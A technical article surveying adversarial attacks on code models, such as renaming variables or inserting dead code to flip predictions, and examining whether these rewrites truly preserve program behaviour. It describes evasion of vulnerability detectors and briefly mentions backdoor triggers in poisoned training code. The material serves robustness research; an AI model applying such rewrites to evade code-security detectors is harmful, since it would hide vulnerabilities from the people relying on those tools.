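# Checking that adversarial program transformations preserve program semantics

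## What does it mean for a rewrite to preserve a program's semantics?

A code model is a neural network, now often a large language model, that takes source code as input and performs tasks such as naming functions, summarising them, or flagging those that probably contain a security hole. Since at least 2019, researchers have tested how stable these predictions are by taking a program the model handles correctly, changing its text in a way that should not affect what the program does, and running the model again. If the answer changes, the prediction depended on something other than the program's behaviour.

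A transformation is a rule for changing programs, such as "rename a variable" or "insert an unused statement". A rewrite is the result of applying the rule to one program.

*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) opens with a short Java method that sorts an array of integers. code2vec, a model that predicts a method's name from its body, predicted `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. Two separate edits changed the prediction, though the method still sorted the array after each one. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to `contains`, at 99.97%. Adding only the declaration of an unused variable, `int upperhexdigits;`, to the original method changed it to `escape`, at 100%.

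Researchers score such tests by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of originally correct predictions that a rewrite turns wrong. If a model was right about 1,000 programs and the attack flips 940 of those answers, the ASR is 94%. Yefet and colleagues reached that rate against code2vec by renaming one variable per method, which they report as 6% robustness. When they inserted one declaration instead, robustness was 21.83%, so the ASR was about 78%. They kept only the methods that code2vec had named correctly, so its accuracy before the attack was 100% by construction. The ASR doesn't measure how accurate the model was originally.

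A changed prediction also doesn't show whether the rewritten program still does what the original did. If a rewrite broke the loop so that the method no longer sorted anything, `sort` would be the wrong name, and a model that stopped predicting it might be responding correctly to the new code. The changed prediction would still count as a success for the attacker.

*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) explains why adversarial changes to code need to preserve semantics. An attacker on an image classifier can change pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Code has no equivalent of an imperceptible change, so researchers instead expect a model to give the same answer for two programs that behave the same way.

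### Inputs, observables and contexts

*What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) gives the usual definition, that two functions are equivalent when they produce the same outputs for the same inputs. Merge sort and insertion sort therefore have the same semantics, because both turn a given list into the same sorted list. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same words to require that the hidden trigger an attacker plants in a program to poison training code must not change the program's outputs.

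This leaves open which inputs count, which outputs count, and what surrounds the program while it runs. To fill the gaps, fix a domain D of allowed inputs, a set of contexts (the callers, classes and libraries among which the program may sit) and a list of observables. The observables might be printed output, the return value, exceptions, whether the program terminates at all, and writes to files or to memory that other code can read. A rewrite P′ preserves the semantics of P if, for every allowed context K and every input x in D,

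Obs(K[P], x) = Obs(K[P′], x)

where K[P] is the program P placed in the context K, and Obs collects everything on the list. A rewrite is valid if it meets this condition under the definition that a study has adopted, and invalid if it does not.

A loop conversion from Maveli and colleagues shows how much hangs on the choices. The original Python code adds up the whole numbers below n:

```
total = 0
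for i in range(n):
    total += i
```

The rewrite uses a different kind of loop:

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total += i
    i += 1
```

For every integer n, the two versions compute the same total, but they can leave i with different values. With n = 5, i ends at 4 in the `for` version and 5 in the `while` version, so a later line that reads i gets a different number. If n is 2.5, the `for` version raises an exception because `range` accepts only integers, whereas the `while` version finishes with a total of 3. The rewrite is therefore valid if D contains only integers and the total is the only observable, but invalid if i is also observable or D includes fractions.

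Adding print statements is a more contentious case, because published work treats it as harmless. Ramakrishnan and colleagues list eight transformations that they label semantics-preserving, and one of them adds a single print statement to the beginning or end of a method. In their opening example, the model code2seq correctly names a Java method `indexOfTarget`, but predicts `search` after some logging statements are added. The method still returns the same value, but the program now prints lines that it did not print before. Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft from a study group of the C standards committee, treats a call to `printf` as an observable event that a compiler may not optimise away, and by that standard the logging rewrite is invalid.

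Print insertion hurt code2seq the most of the eight transformations, lowering its F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) by 10.2 points from 41.4. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 28 publications that apply such transformations and found that five add print statements.

Researchers can reasonably defend print insertion for a naming task, because the right name for the method is still `indexOfTarget` with or without the log line, and that may be enough for the experiment. But this defence depends on the task's correct answer staying the same, and researchers would have to argue for that again with each new task. A model that detects functions that leak data into logs, for example, should change its answer when someone adds logging.

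Context matters most for names that other code can see. Renaming a public function and every call to it in a self-contained program doesn't change how the program runs, but if the same file is shipped as a library, every outside caller that still uses the old name fails. Hort and colleagues counted eight publications that rename functions. The field renaming of Ramakrishnan and colleagues raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Their data points are single methods, but a field belongs to the enclosing class, so the rewrite is valid only if the field's declaration and the class's other methods also use the new name.

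Even running time can be part of the behavior a rewrite must preserve. An engineer writing the controller for a car's brakes would have to include it, though hardly anyone would for a sorting exercise.

### Must the match hold in both directions?

Compiler researchers faced these questions earlier, since compilers also rewrite programs. In *A formally verified compiler back-end*, Leroy (2009) defines seven notions of preservation. The strongest is bisimulation, under which the source program and the compiled program have the same set of possible behaviours. This is too strong for real compilers because C often allows several orders for evaluating the parts of an expression, and the compiler picks one, so the compiled program has fewer possible behaviours than the source.

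A weaker requirement, called backward simulation or refinement, is that every behaviour of the compiled program must also be a behaviour of the source. *Preserving Separation Logic Specifications through Compilation* (2026) gives this as the criterion for CompCert and CakeML, two compilers that come with machine-checked proofs. Leroy weakens it further, so that it applies only to source programs that cannot "go wrong" by executing an undefined operation. He has in mind cases like a division whose result the program never uses, which an optimising compiler deletes. If the divisor is zero, the source program goes wrong but the compiled program runs without trouble. *Mechanized semantics* (2010) states the main notions for any two programs, possibly in different languages, so they apply directly to rewrites of source code.

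Deleting the division is acceptable in a compiler but not in a test of a defect detector. If the model is supposed to flag functions that can crash, the deletion changes the correct answer by turning a defective function into a sound one. The two-way comparison is therefore the safer default for adversarial tests, and researchers who check only refinement should say so.

An even looser notion of Leroy's requires only that the compiled program meet the same specification as the source. If the specification is "print a prime number", a program that prints 11 can replace one that prints 7. The defence of print insertion relies on a notion of this kind, with the model's task as the specification.

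### Undefined behaviour

Division by zero is one kind of undefined behaviour in C, which arises when a program does something for which the language standard places no requirement on the result. For example, if the array `a` has five elements, a program that writes to `a[42]` may crash, overwrite an unrelated variable, or appear to work. Svoboda explains that the standard doesn't fix a result because every implementation would then have to check every array access, and C is designed to avoid the slowdown and complexity this would bring.

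For such inputs, the original program has no fixed behaviour to compare with, which makes a valid rewrite harder to define. For example, whether a rewrite may delete Svoboda's line `x = (x * 4) / 4` depends on the type of x. If x is an unsigned 32-bit number equal to 2,000,000,000, the multiplication can wrap round, as the rules for unsigned numbers allow, and leave x equal to 926,258,176, so deleting the line changes what the program does. If x is signed, overflow is undefined behaviour, so the compiler may assume that it never happens. The program without the line then agrees with the original on every input for which the original has a defined result.

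So the obvious fix is to drop the undefined cases from D, which is possible because whether behaviour is undefined depends on the input. For example, `a[x] = 0` on a five-element array is well defined as long as x is between 0 and 4. *General principles*, a chapter of the C++20 draft standard, lifts its requirements when behaviour is undefined for an implementation "executing that program with that input". Svoboda's study group likewise holds that the standard's guarantees lapse only once a program reaches an undefined state.

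This repair causes a problem for research on vulnerability detection, though, because the inputs it excludes from D are the ones that make the code vulnerable. If a rewrite adds the check `if (x >= 0 && x < 5)` before the array write, the new program behaves exactly like the old one on every input that remains in D. The rewrite therefore counts as valid, even though it removes the vulnerability that the model is supposed to report. A study of vulnerability detectors has to treat the ability to reach undefined behaviour as an observable, or it will mark correct answers as errors.

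Running both programs and comparing the results does not settle such cases either. Svoboda warns against assuming that undefined behaviour observed in a test on one platform will be the same on others.

### A rule for all programs, or one checked rewrite

Calling rewrites "semantics-preserving" can mean that the transformation is correct for every program to which it applies, or that someone compared each rewrite with its original and found no difference. Papers on code models tend not to distinguish these two claims, although the evidence for them is quite different.

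Leroy distinguishes verified compilers from translation validation. A verified compiler comes with a proof that covers every source program it accepts. In translation validation, the compiler is unproved, and a separate validator checks each output. If the validator cannot establish that source and output agree, the system reports an error or, where both are in the same language, keeps the source unchanged. The validator has to reject some correct outputs because equivalence is undecidable in general. Applied to adversarial tests, the same policy would discard every rewrite that the checker cannot approve. The attack would lose some valid rewrites, but every remaining one would have been shown to preserve the program's semantics.

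*Auto-SPT* (2025) checks each pair of original and rewrite. Its search for the strongest combination of transformations returns a rewrite only if an equivalence checker accepts it as equivalent to the original. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) describes a procedure that falls in between. It tries each candidate transformation on sample programs with predictable input and output, and discards the candidate if any sample behaves differently afterwards. This tests the general claim by sampling, so a transformation that passes may still break a program with a feature that none of the samples had.

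Semantic preservation is harder to establish when attackers chain transformations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues apply up to five in a row, and their eight transformations allow 32,768 chains of that length. If each transformation preserved the semantics of all programs under the same definition, every chain would too. Evidence that some single-step rewrites were correct is not enough to show that every chain is.

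### How strong is each check?

Checks on an individual rewrite vary considerably in how much they can establish. From weakest to strongest, they are whether the rewrite parses, compiles, passes the tests written for the original, survives differential fuzzing (running both programs on many generated inputs and looking for any difference), and has a proof of equivalence. The table below shows changes to the sorting method from Yefet and colleagues. Each change passes the check in its row but fails a stronger one.

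| Check that the rewrite passes | Change to the sorting method | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | `array` becomes `ttypes` in the parameter list only | The body refers to a variable that no longer exists, and the compiler rejects it (unless the class has a field called `array`) |
| It compiles | `>` becomes `<` in the comparison | The method sorts in descending order |
| It passes tests on small numbers | `array[j] > array[j+1]` becomes `array[j] - array[j+1] > 0` | The subtraction overflows when the two numbers lie far apart |
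| It survives fuzzing on short arrays | The inner loop counter changes type from `int` to `short` | The method throws an exception on arrays of more than 32,768 elements |

The subtraction would be correct in ordinary algebra, but a Java `int` cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, so 2,000,000,000 minus −2,000,000,000 wraps round to −294,967,296, the condition fails, and the two numbers stay in the wrong order. Tests with single-digit numbers never trigger this, while a fuzzer that draws from the full `int` range will do so almost immediately. The bug in the `short` counter is harder to catch. The counter overflows after 32,767 and becomes a negative array index, which a fuzzer limited to arrays of a thousand elements cannot trigger. Only a proof attempt or a fuzzer with longer arrays would expose it.

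The counter also illustrates Leroy's remark that when a compiler unrolls a loop, it introduces boundary conditions that are not apparent in the source loop, so the test plan has to grow to cover them. Tests written for the original program target its edge cases and can miss new ones that a rewrite introduces.

Below the level of proof, the order is only a rule of thumb. A fuzzer with badly chosen inputs can miss a difference that one good test would catch, and test suites vary widely. Maveli and colleagues built their benchmark from MBPP, a collection of Python exercises with three test cases each, and they acknowledge that no test suite can cover every input and edge case. A proof covers only the domain, contexts and observables in its statement. For example, a proof that two methods always return the same value does not show that they print the same output.

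### The assumption behind the early attacks

Yefet and colleagues chose transformations that need very little program analysis. They rename variables and add dead code (code that never runs, or whose execution has no observable effect), changes that they say "can be safely applied without any semantic analysis". They note that many other transformations exist, such as reordering independent statements, but that those would require a deeper analysis of the program.

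That is a claim about all programs. It is plausible for the changes they actually made, which were renaming a single local variable or inserting a single unused declaration. They also verified that each new name did not collide with an existing variable. This check is sensible, but it is already a small semantic analysis, and how much it guarantees depends on which existing names it covers.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues write more bluntly that, after an attack, the program "must have the same behavior as the original". They extend the semantics-preserving label beyond local variables and unused declarations to renaming parameters and fields, unrolling a `while` loop by one step, adding print statements, and wrapping the whole method in a try/catch block. The block rethrows any exception it catches, because callers would notice if it swallowed the exception. They too restrict names, requiring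 different placeholders within one rewrite to receive different names.

The two transformations that Yefet and colleagues called safe became standard in the field. Among the 28 publications that Hort and colleagues collected, 25 rename variables and 12 add dead code. *Auto-SPT* includes a list of past work in which ten of the eleven entries use variable renaming. If the safety claim is wrong, or true only under conditions that researchers seldom check, the problem affects much of the literature.

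There is reason to doubt the assumption that these transformations preserve semantics. Leroy reports that many translations that the compiler literature treats as obvious were "surprisingly tricky to prove correct formally". Hort and colleagues checked 39 published transformations by hand and found that 23 of them changed what programs do. The following sections test this assumption, starting with variable renaming.

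## How can renaming a variable change what a program does?

A declaration creates a named variable, as `int count = 800;` does in Java. A use reads or changes that variable, as `count = temp;` does. The scope of a declaration is the code where its name is available. A binding links each use to the declaration it refers to, and a compiler works out these links ("resolves" the names) from the language's scope rules. Python has no separate variable declarations, so an assignment serves as the declaration.

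Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) give an example of a renaming that preserves behavior in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*. Their Java program counts how often each number in a list can be halved before it becomes odd, and prints the smallest count. Renaming `count` to `nil` makes a code model misclassify the program as the solution to a different exercise, but doesn't change what the program does. The program declares `count` once and uses it three times. All three uses still refer to that declaration after the renaming, and nothing else in the program is named `nil`.

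*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) lists twelve attack methods, ten of which replace identifiers, such as the names of variables and functions. Whether a replacement preserves semantics depends on the new name and the names already in the program.

### A renaming that turns 6 into 0

This C code adds up the n elements of an array:

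```
int total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    int x = a[i];
    total += x;
}
return total;
```

Suppose someone renames `total` to `x`, changing the declaration and both uses:

```
int x = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    int x = a[i];
    x += x;
}
return x;
```

On the array {1, 2, 3}, the original returns 6 and the rewrite returns 0. The loop body has its own `x`, which hides the outer one. Each pass copies an element into the inner `x`, doubles it and discards it. The outer `x` stays 0, and the last line returns it.

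The rewrite compiles in C but silently changes the program's behaviour, because an inner declaration can hide an outer one of the same name, which is called shadowing. Java gives a compile error instead, because a local variable cannot redeclare another local variable that is still in scope.

In C, both versions return 0 on an empty array and on {5, −5}, so those inputs don't reveal the error. The rewrite can also introduce undefined behaviour. On an array containing only 2,000,000,000, the original returns that number, but the rewrite doubles it, which overflows a 32-bit `int`.

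### The condition for a safe renaming

*Capture-Avoiding and Hygienic Program Transformations (incl. Proofs)* (Erdweg, van der Storm and Dai, 2014) describes bindings with a name graph. Every occurrence of a name in the program has its own label, and V is the set of labels. A function ρ maps each use to its declaration. It is partial because some uses, such as a call to a library function, have no declaration in the program.

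A renaming changes how names are spelled but leaves every occurrence in place, so one can compare the graph before (ρ) with the graph after (ρ′). The renaming preserves the bindings if

ρ′(u) = ρ(u) for every use u,

where a use without a declaration before must also have none afterwards. In other words, every use must resolve to the same declaration before and after. The `total` example has three uses that matter:

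| Use in the original | Declaration before | Declaration after |
|---|---|---|
| `total` in `total += x` | Outer | Inner |
| `x` in `total += x` | Inner | Inner |
| `total` in `return total` | Outer | Outer |

One use out of three changed its declaration, and that was enough to turn 6 into 0.

Recent attack papers often argue instead that renaming preserves behaviour because it is consistent, meaning that the attack changes every occurrence of the old name. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) gives this as the reason renaming "typically does not alter the underlying logic or data flow". *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) also replaces each name uniformly, and claims that changing only user-defined identifiers preserves a program's structure and compilability. But the renaming of `total` to `x` was consistent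 too, and it still broke the C program's behaviour and would have stopped a Java version from compiling. The error came from the new name, and changing every occurrence of the old name does not prevent such errors.

*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) adds a rule that different identifiers must receive different new names, and concludes that the syntax tree, which a parser builds to show how the parts of a program nest, keeps its structure. But an unchanged structure is weak evidence that the program still behaves the same, because the function that returns 0 has a tree of the same shape as the function that returns 6.

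A stricter form of this rule does work for ordinary scope rules. It requires different names in the code to stay different, including names that the attack leaves alone. Two occurrences then have the same spelling after the renaming exactly when they had the same spelling before. C and Java resolve names by their positions and by which of them match, so every binding survives. The simplest way to comply is to pick a fresh name, one that occurs nowhere in the code. The binding condition doesn't require a fresh name, because `total` could safely become `x` if the only other `x` were in an unrelated function, but freshness is much easier to check.

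### What the new name can run into

Two declarations collide when they end up with the same name in the same scope. C and Java compilers reject this for local variables, but Python accepts it, because a second assignment to a name simply overwrites the first:

```
low = 1
high = 10
print(high - low)
```

This prints 9. If someone renames `high` to `low`, the second line overwrites the 1 with 10 and the program prints 0.

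In the `total` example, renaming the outer variable let the inner declaration capture one of its uses. Renaming the inner variable can also cause capture. If someone renames the inner `x` to `total` and leaves the outer `total` unchanged, the inner declaration captures the existing use of `total` in the loop, and the function again returns 0. A check that looks only at the uses of the renamed variable would miss this.

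Capture can also involve a name that comes from outside the function, such as a field of the surrounding class. Gąsienica (2009), in *Sound and Extensible Renaming for Java*, a set of seminar slides on a research paper of the same title, uses this class:

```
class A {
    int x;
    A(int y) { x = y; }
}
```

The constructor copies its parameter `y` into the field `x`. Renaming `y` to `x` turns the assignment into `x = x`, which copies the parameter to itself. `new A(5)` then creates an object whose field is 0 instead of 5. Java compiles this version because it allows a parameter to shadow a field, although it forbids the shadowing in the `total` example.

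Library names cause similar trouble. A Python function that ends in `return total / len(xs)` stops working if `total` is renamed to `len`, because the program then tries to call a number as a function. The same renaming is harmless in a function that never calls `len`. C compilers catch many of these cases, and *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) reports 131 renamings that failed to compile because the new names collided with header symbols such as `printf`.

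Renaming a variable to a reserved word such as `while` is the easiest mistake to detect, because the parser rejects it. Reserved words differ between languages, so each language needs its own filter. For example, `class` is an ordinary name in C but reserved in C++, Java and Python. Wen and colleagues' `nil` is legal in Java but would fail in Ruby.

### How a tool finds the occurrences to change

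A renaming tool also has to decide which pieces of the program are occurrences of the old name. The more it analyses the program, the fewer errors it makes:

| Method | What the tool replaces | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text substitution | Every matching run of characters | With `total` to `x`, `subtotal` becomes `subx`, and a program that printed "total: 6" prints "x: 6" |
| Tokens | Every whole identifier with that spelling | With a C++ local variable `first`, the library field in `p.first` changes too, and the program no longer compiles |
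| Syntax tree | Identifiers in a chosen role, such as variables but not fields | The tool cannot tell apart two variables that share a name, and the new name can still cause capture |
| Resolved bindings | Only the uses that belong to the chosen declaration | The new name can cause capture unless the tool resolves all names again afterwards, and names inside strings or other files stay as they were |

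Before a program is parsed, a tokeniser splits its text into tokens, such as identifiers, numbers and strings. A renaming tool that works on tokens leaves strings unchanged, which is usually correct. Python's f-strings are an exception, because `f"{total}"` uses the variable `total`. Until version 3.12, Python's own tokeniser returned the whole f-string as a single string, so a tool that relied on it would rename `total` everywhere else and leave the f-string using a name that was no longer defined.

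Syntax trees solve the problem with `p.first`, because the tree marks `first` as a field. But the tree does not record which declaration each use of a name refers to. If one Python function has a local variable `count` and another reads a global `count` that other files import, a tool that matches variables by spelling will rename both and break the imports.

Resolving the bindings fixes that too, but it only identifies which occurrences to change. A tool could rename exactly the declaration and both uses of `total` and still produce the function that returns 0. To detect the capture, the tool has to resolve the names again in the rewritten program and compare the two sets of bindings.

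### Names that other code spells out

The binding condition assumes that a name does nothing except connect a use to its declaration. In many programs, though, other code depends on how the name is spelled.

Python lets callers pass arguments by name. For a function that starts with `def area(width, height):`, a caller can write `area(width=3, height=4)`. If someone renames `width` to `w` throughout the function, every use inside it still refers to the same parameter, but the call raises an error because the function no longer has a parameter called `width`. C and Java don't let callers pass arguments by name, so renaming a parameter is safer there.

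Names can also appear as strings. The Python expression `getattr(config, "timeout", 30)` looks up the attribute `timeout` and returns 30 if there is none. If the attribute's value is 5 and someone renames it to `limit` wherever it occurs as an identifier, the expression returns 30 instead of 5, without an error. Java offers a similar lookup through reflection, which inspects classes at runtime. A call to `getDeclaredField("count")` throws an exception once the field has another name. Libraries that convert Java objects to JSON often take the keys from the field names, so renaming a field can change the program's output even if no string in the code contains the field's name.

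Renaming methods in Java adds a further difficulty, because a subclass method replaces (overrides) a parent class method only if their names match. Suppose `Shape` has a method `area()` that returns 0, and `Square` overrides it with the correct formula. If a transformation renames only the version in `Square` to `size()`, code that calls `area()` on a square gets 0. The compiler reports an error only if the programmer added the optional `@Override` annotation. Renaming can also create an override. If a class has a public method `describe()` that returns a string, and someone renames it to `toString()`, Java calls it whenever the program prints an object of that class.

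The two `area()` methods are declared separately, but they have to be renamed together. In *Characterising Renaming within OCaml's Module System*, Rowe, Férée and colleagues (2018) address the same problem in OCaml, where modules can link declarations in different places. They also list more ordinary obstacles in real code, such as multiple files, preprocessors and build systems. For the part of OCaml they formalise, they count a renaming as correct exactly when it preserves both the bindings and these links between declarations.

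Researchers who control both a function and the code that calls it can change the name in both places. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) renames only identifiers that meet eligibility conditions. When it renames a function in the completion task, it also changes the entry point that the evaluation calls. This is valid if the function and its tests count as one program.

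### Earlier solutions from programming-language research

A refactoring is a change to the structure of code that should not affect its behaviour. *Renaming For Everyone* (Misteli, 2021) describes renaming as the most commonly applied refactoring. Most development environments offer it as a menu command, so the problems above are older than code models.

*Sound and Extensible Renaming for Java* (Schäfer, Ekman and de Moor, 2008), the paper behind Gąsienica's slides, describes a method that works out how to write each name at risk of changing its meaning so that it still refers to the intended declaration. In effect, this runs the compiler's name lookup backwards. In Gąsienica's example, the parameter can be renamed to `x` if the constructor reads `this.x = x`, since `this.x` always means the field. Existing tools instead checked a list of preconditions before renaming. They changed bindings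 by accident if the list was too short, and refused renamings that could have worked if it was too strict. According to the abstract on Researchr, a bibliography website, Schäfer, Ekman and de Moor built the method into an extensible Java compiler, integrated it in the Eclipse development environment, and showed examples on which other tools failed. In *Specification, Implementation and Verification of Refactorings*, Schäfer (2010) still called the implementation of refactorings "notoriously complex".

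Erdweg and colleagues wanted a repair that would work for many languages and for any kind of transformation. Their algorithm, name-fix, compares the name graphs before and after and looks for uses that have acquired the wrong declaration. It then gives the capturing declaration a fresh name, along with the uses that belong to it, and resolves the names again. It may need several rounds, because removing one capture can expose another by a declaration further out. Applied to the `total` example, this would keep the new name `x` for the sum and rename the inner variable:

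```
int x = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    int x0 = a[i];
    x += x0;
}
return x;
```

After this repair, the function returns 6 again, but the model's input contains two changed names instead of the one the experimenter meant to change. For an adversarial test, it is simpler to reject the original renaming and try another name.

Erdweg and colleagues also examined nine implementations of a small language for writing questionnaires, each of which generated Java or web code from the questionnaire. Eight of the nine were prone to capture, even though the developers of the underlying tools had written most of the implementations themselves. Some broke when a question was named `container` or `questions`, because the generated code already used those names. Some errors stopped the generated Java from compiling, while others let it run but made it silently skip questions when it saved the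 answers.

Their original algorithm assumes that it has the whole program and may rename any name without a declaration. *Modular Capture Avoidance for Program Transformations* (2015) drops this assumption for programs divided into modules. Renaming a name that a module exports affects all of the module's clients, and renaming one that it imports would mean editing other people's code. The extended algorithm avoids renaming exports where it can and passes unavoidable changes on to clients.

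### What MHM, ALERT and CODA check

These methods need a resolver that can find the declarations, but datasets for code models often contain single functions without their headers, classes or imports. Three well-known attacks use simpler filters on the new name instead.

*Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced MHM, which renames variables and functions defined in the code it attacks. MHM replaces every occurrence of the old name with a new one, which must be a legal identifier and must not match any name that the code declares. It rejects renaming `total` to `x`, because the loop declares `x`. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these constraints guarantee that the renamed program produces the same output as the original on every legal input.

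That conclusion is too strong for the rule as stated, because code can use names that it does not declare. For example, a C++ file might import the standard library's names with `using namespace std;`, define a function `smaller(int, int)`, and later call the library's `max` on two integers. Since the file does not declare `max`, the rule allows `smaller` to be renamed to `max`. When an ordinary function and a library template fit a call equally well, C++ calls the ordinary function, so the existing call to `max` now returns the smaller number.

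Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on 1,000 correctly classified C/C++ programs per model and report that all of its successful attacks were valid. On one of the models, only 11.1% were valid for a baseline that replaced words without regard for programming rules, mostly because its programs did not compile. Even a simple filter therefore removes most of the invalid programs. They also say that MHM's rewrites gave identical results on the test cases, but call this "obvious" because MHM guarantees it by design. It is therefore unclear how much the 100% figure depends on running the programs.

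*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALERT, which has a stricter filter. ALERT discards illegal names and keywords, and it renames only local variables that the snippet defines and initialises. The new name must not already occur in the code, even as the name of a library function that the code calls. ALERT also skips variables that share a name with a field, which avoids the `p.first` problem. It finds variables with tree-sitter, as the README of its code repository, *attack pretrain models of code*, also describes. Tree-sitter builds syntax trees for many languages but does not resolve names.

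CODA, presented in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Models of Code via Code Difference Reduction* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023), extracts identifiers with tree-sitter and replaces them with names from other programs. A new name must not already exist in the program under attack. CODA renames identifiers one at a time, so a name that was unused at the start may be taken by a later step. At each step, it therefore discards any replacement that would create a repeated identifier.

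Applied to the examples above, the rules as the papers state them give these results:

| Proposed renaming | MHM | ALERT | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` to `x` in the summing loop | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| `y` to `x` in the constructor of `A`, without the rest of the class | Allows | Rejects | Rejects |
| `smaller` to `max` in the C++ file | Allows | Rejects | Rejects, if called functions count as identifiers |
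| `width` to `w` in the Python function, with callers in another file | Allows | Allows, if parameters count as local variables | Allows |

The constructor matters because later studies applied MHM beyond the complete C/C++ files on which Zhang and colleagues tested it. Yang and colleagues extended it to Python and Java to compare it with ALERT, and their Java data consist of single methods. A single method does not include the declarations of the fields it uses, so a rule that checks only declared names cannot protect those fields. The perfect validity rate from the original experiment therefore does not carry over to single methods.

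ALERT and CODA nearly follow the fresh-name rule. That is enough for a local variable in an ordinary function, as long as the parser finds every occurrence and no C macro hides one. Parameters are less clear. By its description, ALERT renames only variables initialised in the snippet, but the paper's opening example renames a function's parameter from `buffer` to `queue`. This is harmless in C, the language of the example. In Python, which ALERT also attacks, the same edit breaks any caller that passes the argument by name, and no check on the new name can detect this.

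## When does inserted dead code change behaviour?

Yefet and colleagues considered both renaming variables and adding dead code safe. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a literature review, reports a frequency of 64.5% for dead-code insertion, second only to identifier renaming at 86.5%. *SCRBench* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about semantic changes in code, still uses the technique, inserting code behind conditions that are always false.

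Researchers use "dead code" to mean three different things, and inserting any of them preserves a program's behaviour only under certain conditions.

### Three kinds of dead code

Unreachable code sits behind a condition that is never true. An unused computation runs, but nothing reads its result. Ten of the 28 publications that Hort and colleagues collected add unused variables. Cancelling operations also run, and they act on values the program needs, but they are supposed to leave those values unchanged. Five of the publications add a neutral element, such as 0 in a sum.

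| Kind | Example in Java | Harmless if |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code | `if (false) { int k = 0; }` | The condition is false on every allowed input, evaluating it has no side effects and raises no exception, and the block's presence doesn't change the meaning of the code around it |
| Unused computation | `int k = 7 * 6;` | The computation finishes without an exception, has no side effects, and stores its result under a name that no other code uses |
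| Cancelling operations | `x = x + 1; x = x - 1;` | The operations restore the old value exactly, whatever it was, without side effects or exceptions, and no other code reads `x` in between |

A side effect is anything that an evaluation does besides producing a value, such as changing a variable or printing a line.

Operations that cancel in ordinary algebra may not cancel in a program. The example in the table works for every Java `int`, because a number that overflows when 1 is added wraps back when 1 is subtracted. With floating-point numbers, `x + 1e16 - 1e16` gives 0 when `x` is 1, because the sum is too large to be stored precisely enough to keep the extra 1. Adding an empty string to a Java string can also change its value, because if `s` is `null`, `s + ""` is the four-letter text "null".

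In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote whole Python repositories to test AI agents that fix software issues. One of their 14 transformations inserts `not not` only in front of the conditions of `if` and `while` statements. This restriction is necessary because a condition is only checked for being true or false, while code elsewhere may need the value itself, and `not not 5` gives `True` instead of 5.

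### Guards and initialisers that do something

The condition in front of an unreachable block, its guard, runs even though the block does not. This Java code has an inserted second line:

```
int i = 0;
if (i++ < 0) { int k = 0; }
return a[i];
```

Without the insertion, the code returns `a[0]`. The guard checks whether the old value of `i` is less than 0, which is false, and raises `i` to 1. The block never runs, but the code now returns `a[1]`.

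Other guards have no side effects but are not always false. A square is never negative in algebra, so someone might insert the first line here:

```
if (n * n < 0) { n = 0; }
return n;
```

If `n` is 50,000, the product is too large for a Java `int` and wraps round to −1,794,967,296. The supposedly dead block then runs, and the method returns 0 instead of 50,000.

An unused computation can cause the same trouble through its initialiser, the expression that gives a new variable its first value. In this Python program, the second line is the insertion:

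```
names = iter(["Ada", "Grace"])
k = next(names)
print(next(names))
```

The original prints "Ada". Each call to `next` uses up one item of the list, so the rewrite prints "Grace", although nothing reads `k`.

An initialiser can also fail. Inserting `int k = 100 / n;` into a Java method that works for every `n` makes the method throw an exception when `n` is 0. Leroy discusses the reverse case, a compiler optimisation that removes a crash by deleting an unused division.

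### Declarations that hide a name

A declaration can change behaviour even without an initialiser. Here someone has inserted `int total;` into the method `clear`:

```
class Cart {
    int total = 5;
    void clear() {
        int total;
        total = 0;
    }
}
```

Before the insertion, `clear` set the cart's total to 0. Afterwards, it sets the new local variable to 0 and leaves the cart's total at 5. This is shadowing, as in the renaming examples, and the program still compiles. If the method had read `total` before assigning to it, the compiler would have reported an uninitialised variable.

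Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, insert an unused string declaration into a randomly chosen basic block (a run of statements without branches) of a Java method. Their renaming transformation requires a new name that doesn't already exist in the scope, but they state no such rule for the inserted declaration. If the new variable has the same name as a field that the method uses later, the insertion can fail in the same way as in `Cart`.

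### How code that never runs can still matter

Python makes it possible to break a function with an assignment that never happens. This program defines a rate and a function that uses it:

```
rate = 3

def price(n):
    return n * rate
```

`price(2)` returns 6. Now someone inserts an unreachable assignment:

```
rate = 3

def price(n):
    if False:
        rate = 1
    return n * rate
```

`price(2)` now raises an `UnboundLocalError`. Python decides which names are local to a function before running it, by looking for assignments anywhere in the body. The assignment to `rate` therefore makes `rate` local throughout `price`, and the last line tries to read it before it has a value. The same two lines would be harmless outside a function, where they would refer to the global `rate`.

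`yield` has an even larger effect. A Python function that contains it anywhere, even behind `if False`, becomes a generator. Calling a generator returns an object that will run the body later. If someone inserted `if False: yield` into the original `price`, `price(2)` would return such an object instead of 6. Transfer Code, a transformation in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, copies code from unrelated programs into unreachable branches and loops. A `yield` in the copied code would change the function that receives it, even though the copied code never runs.

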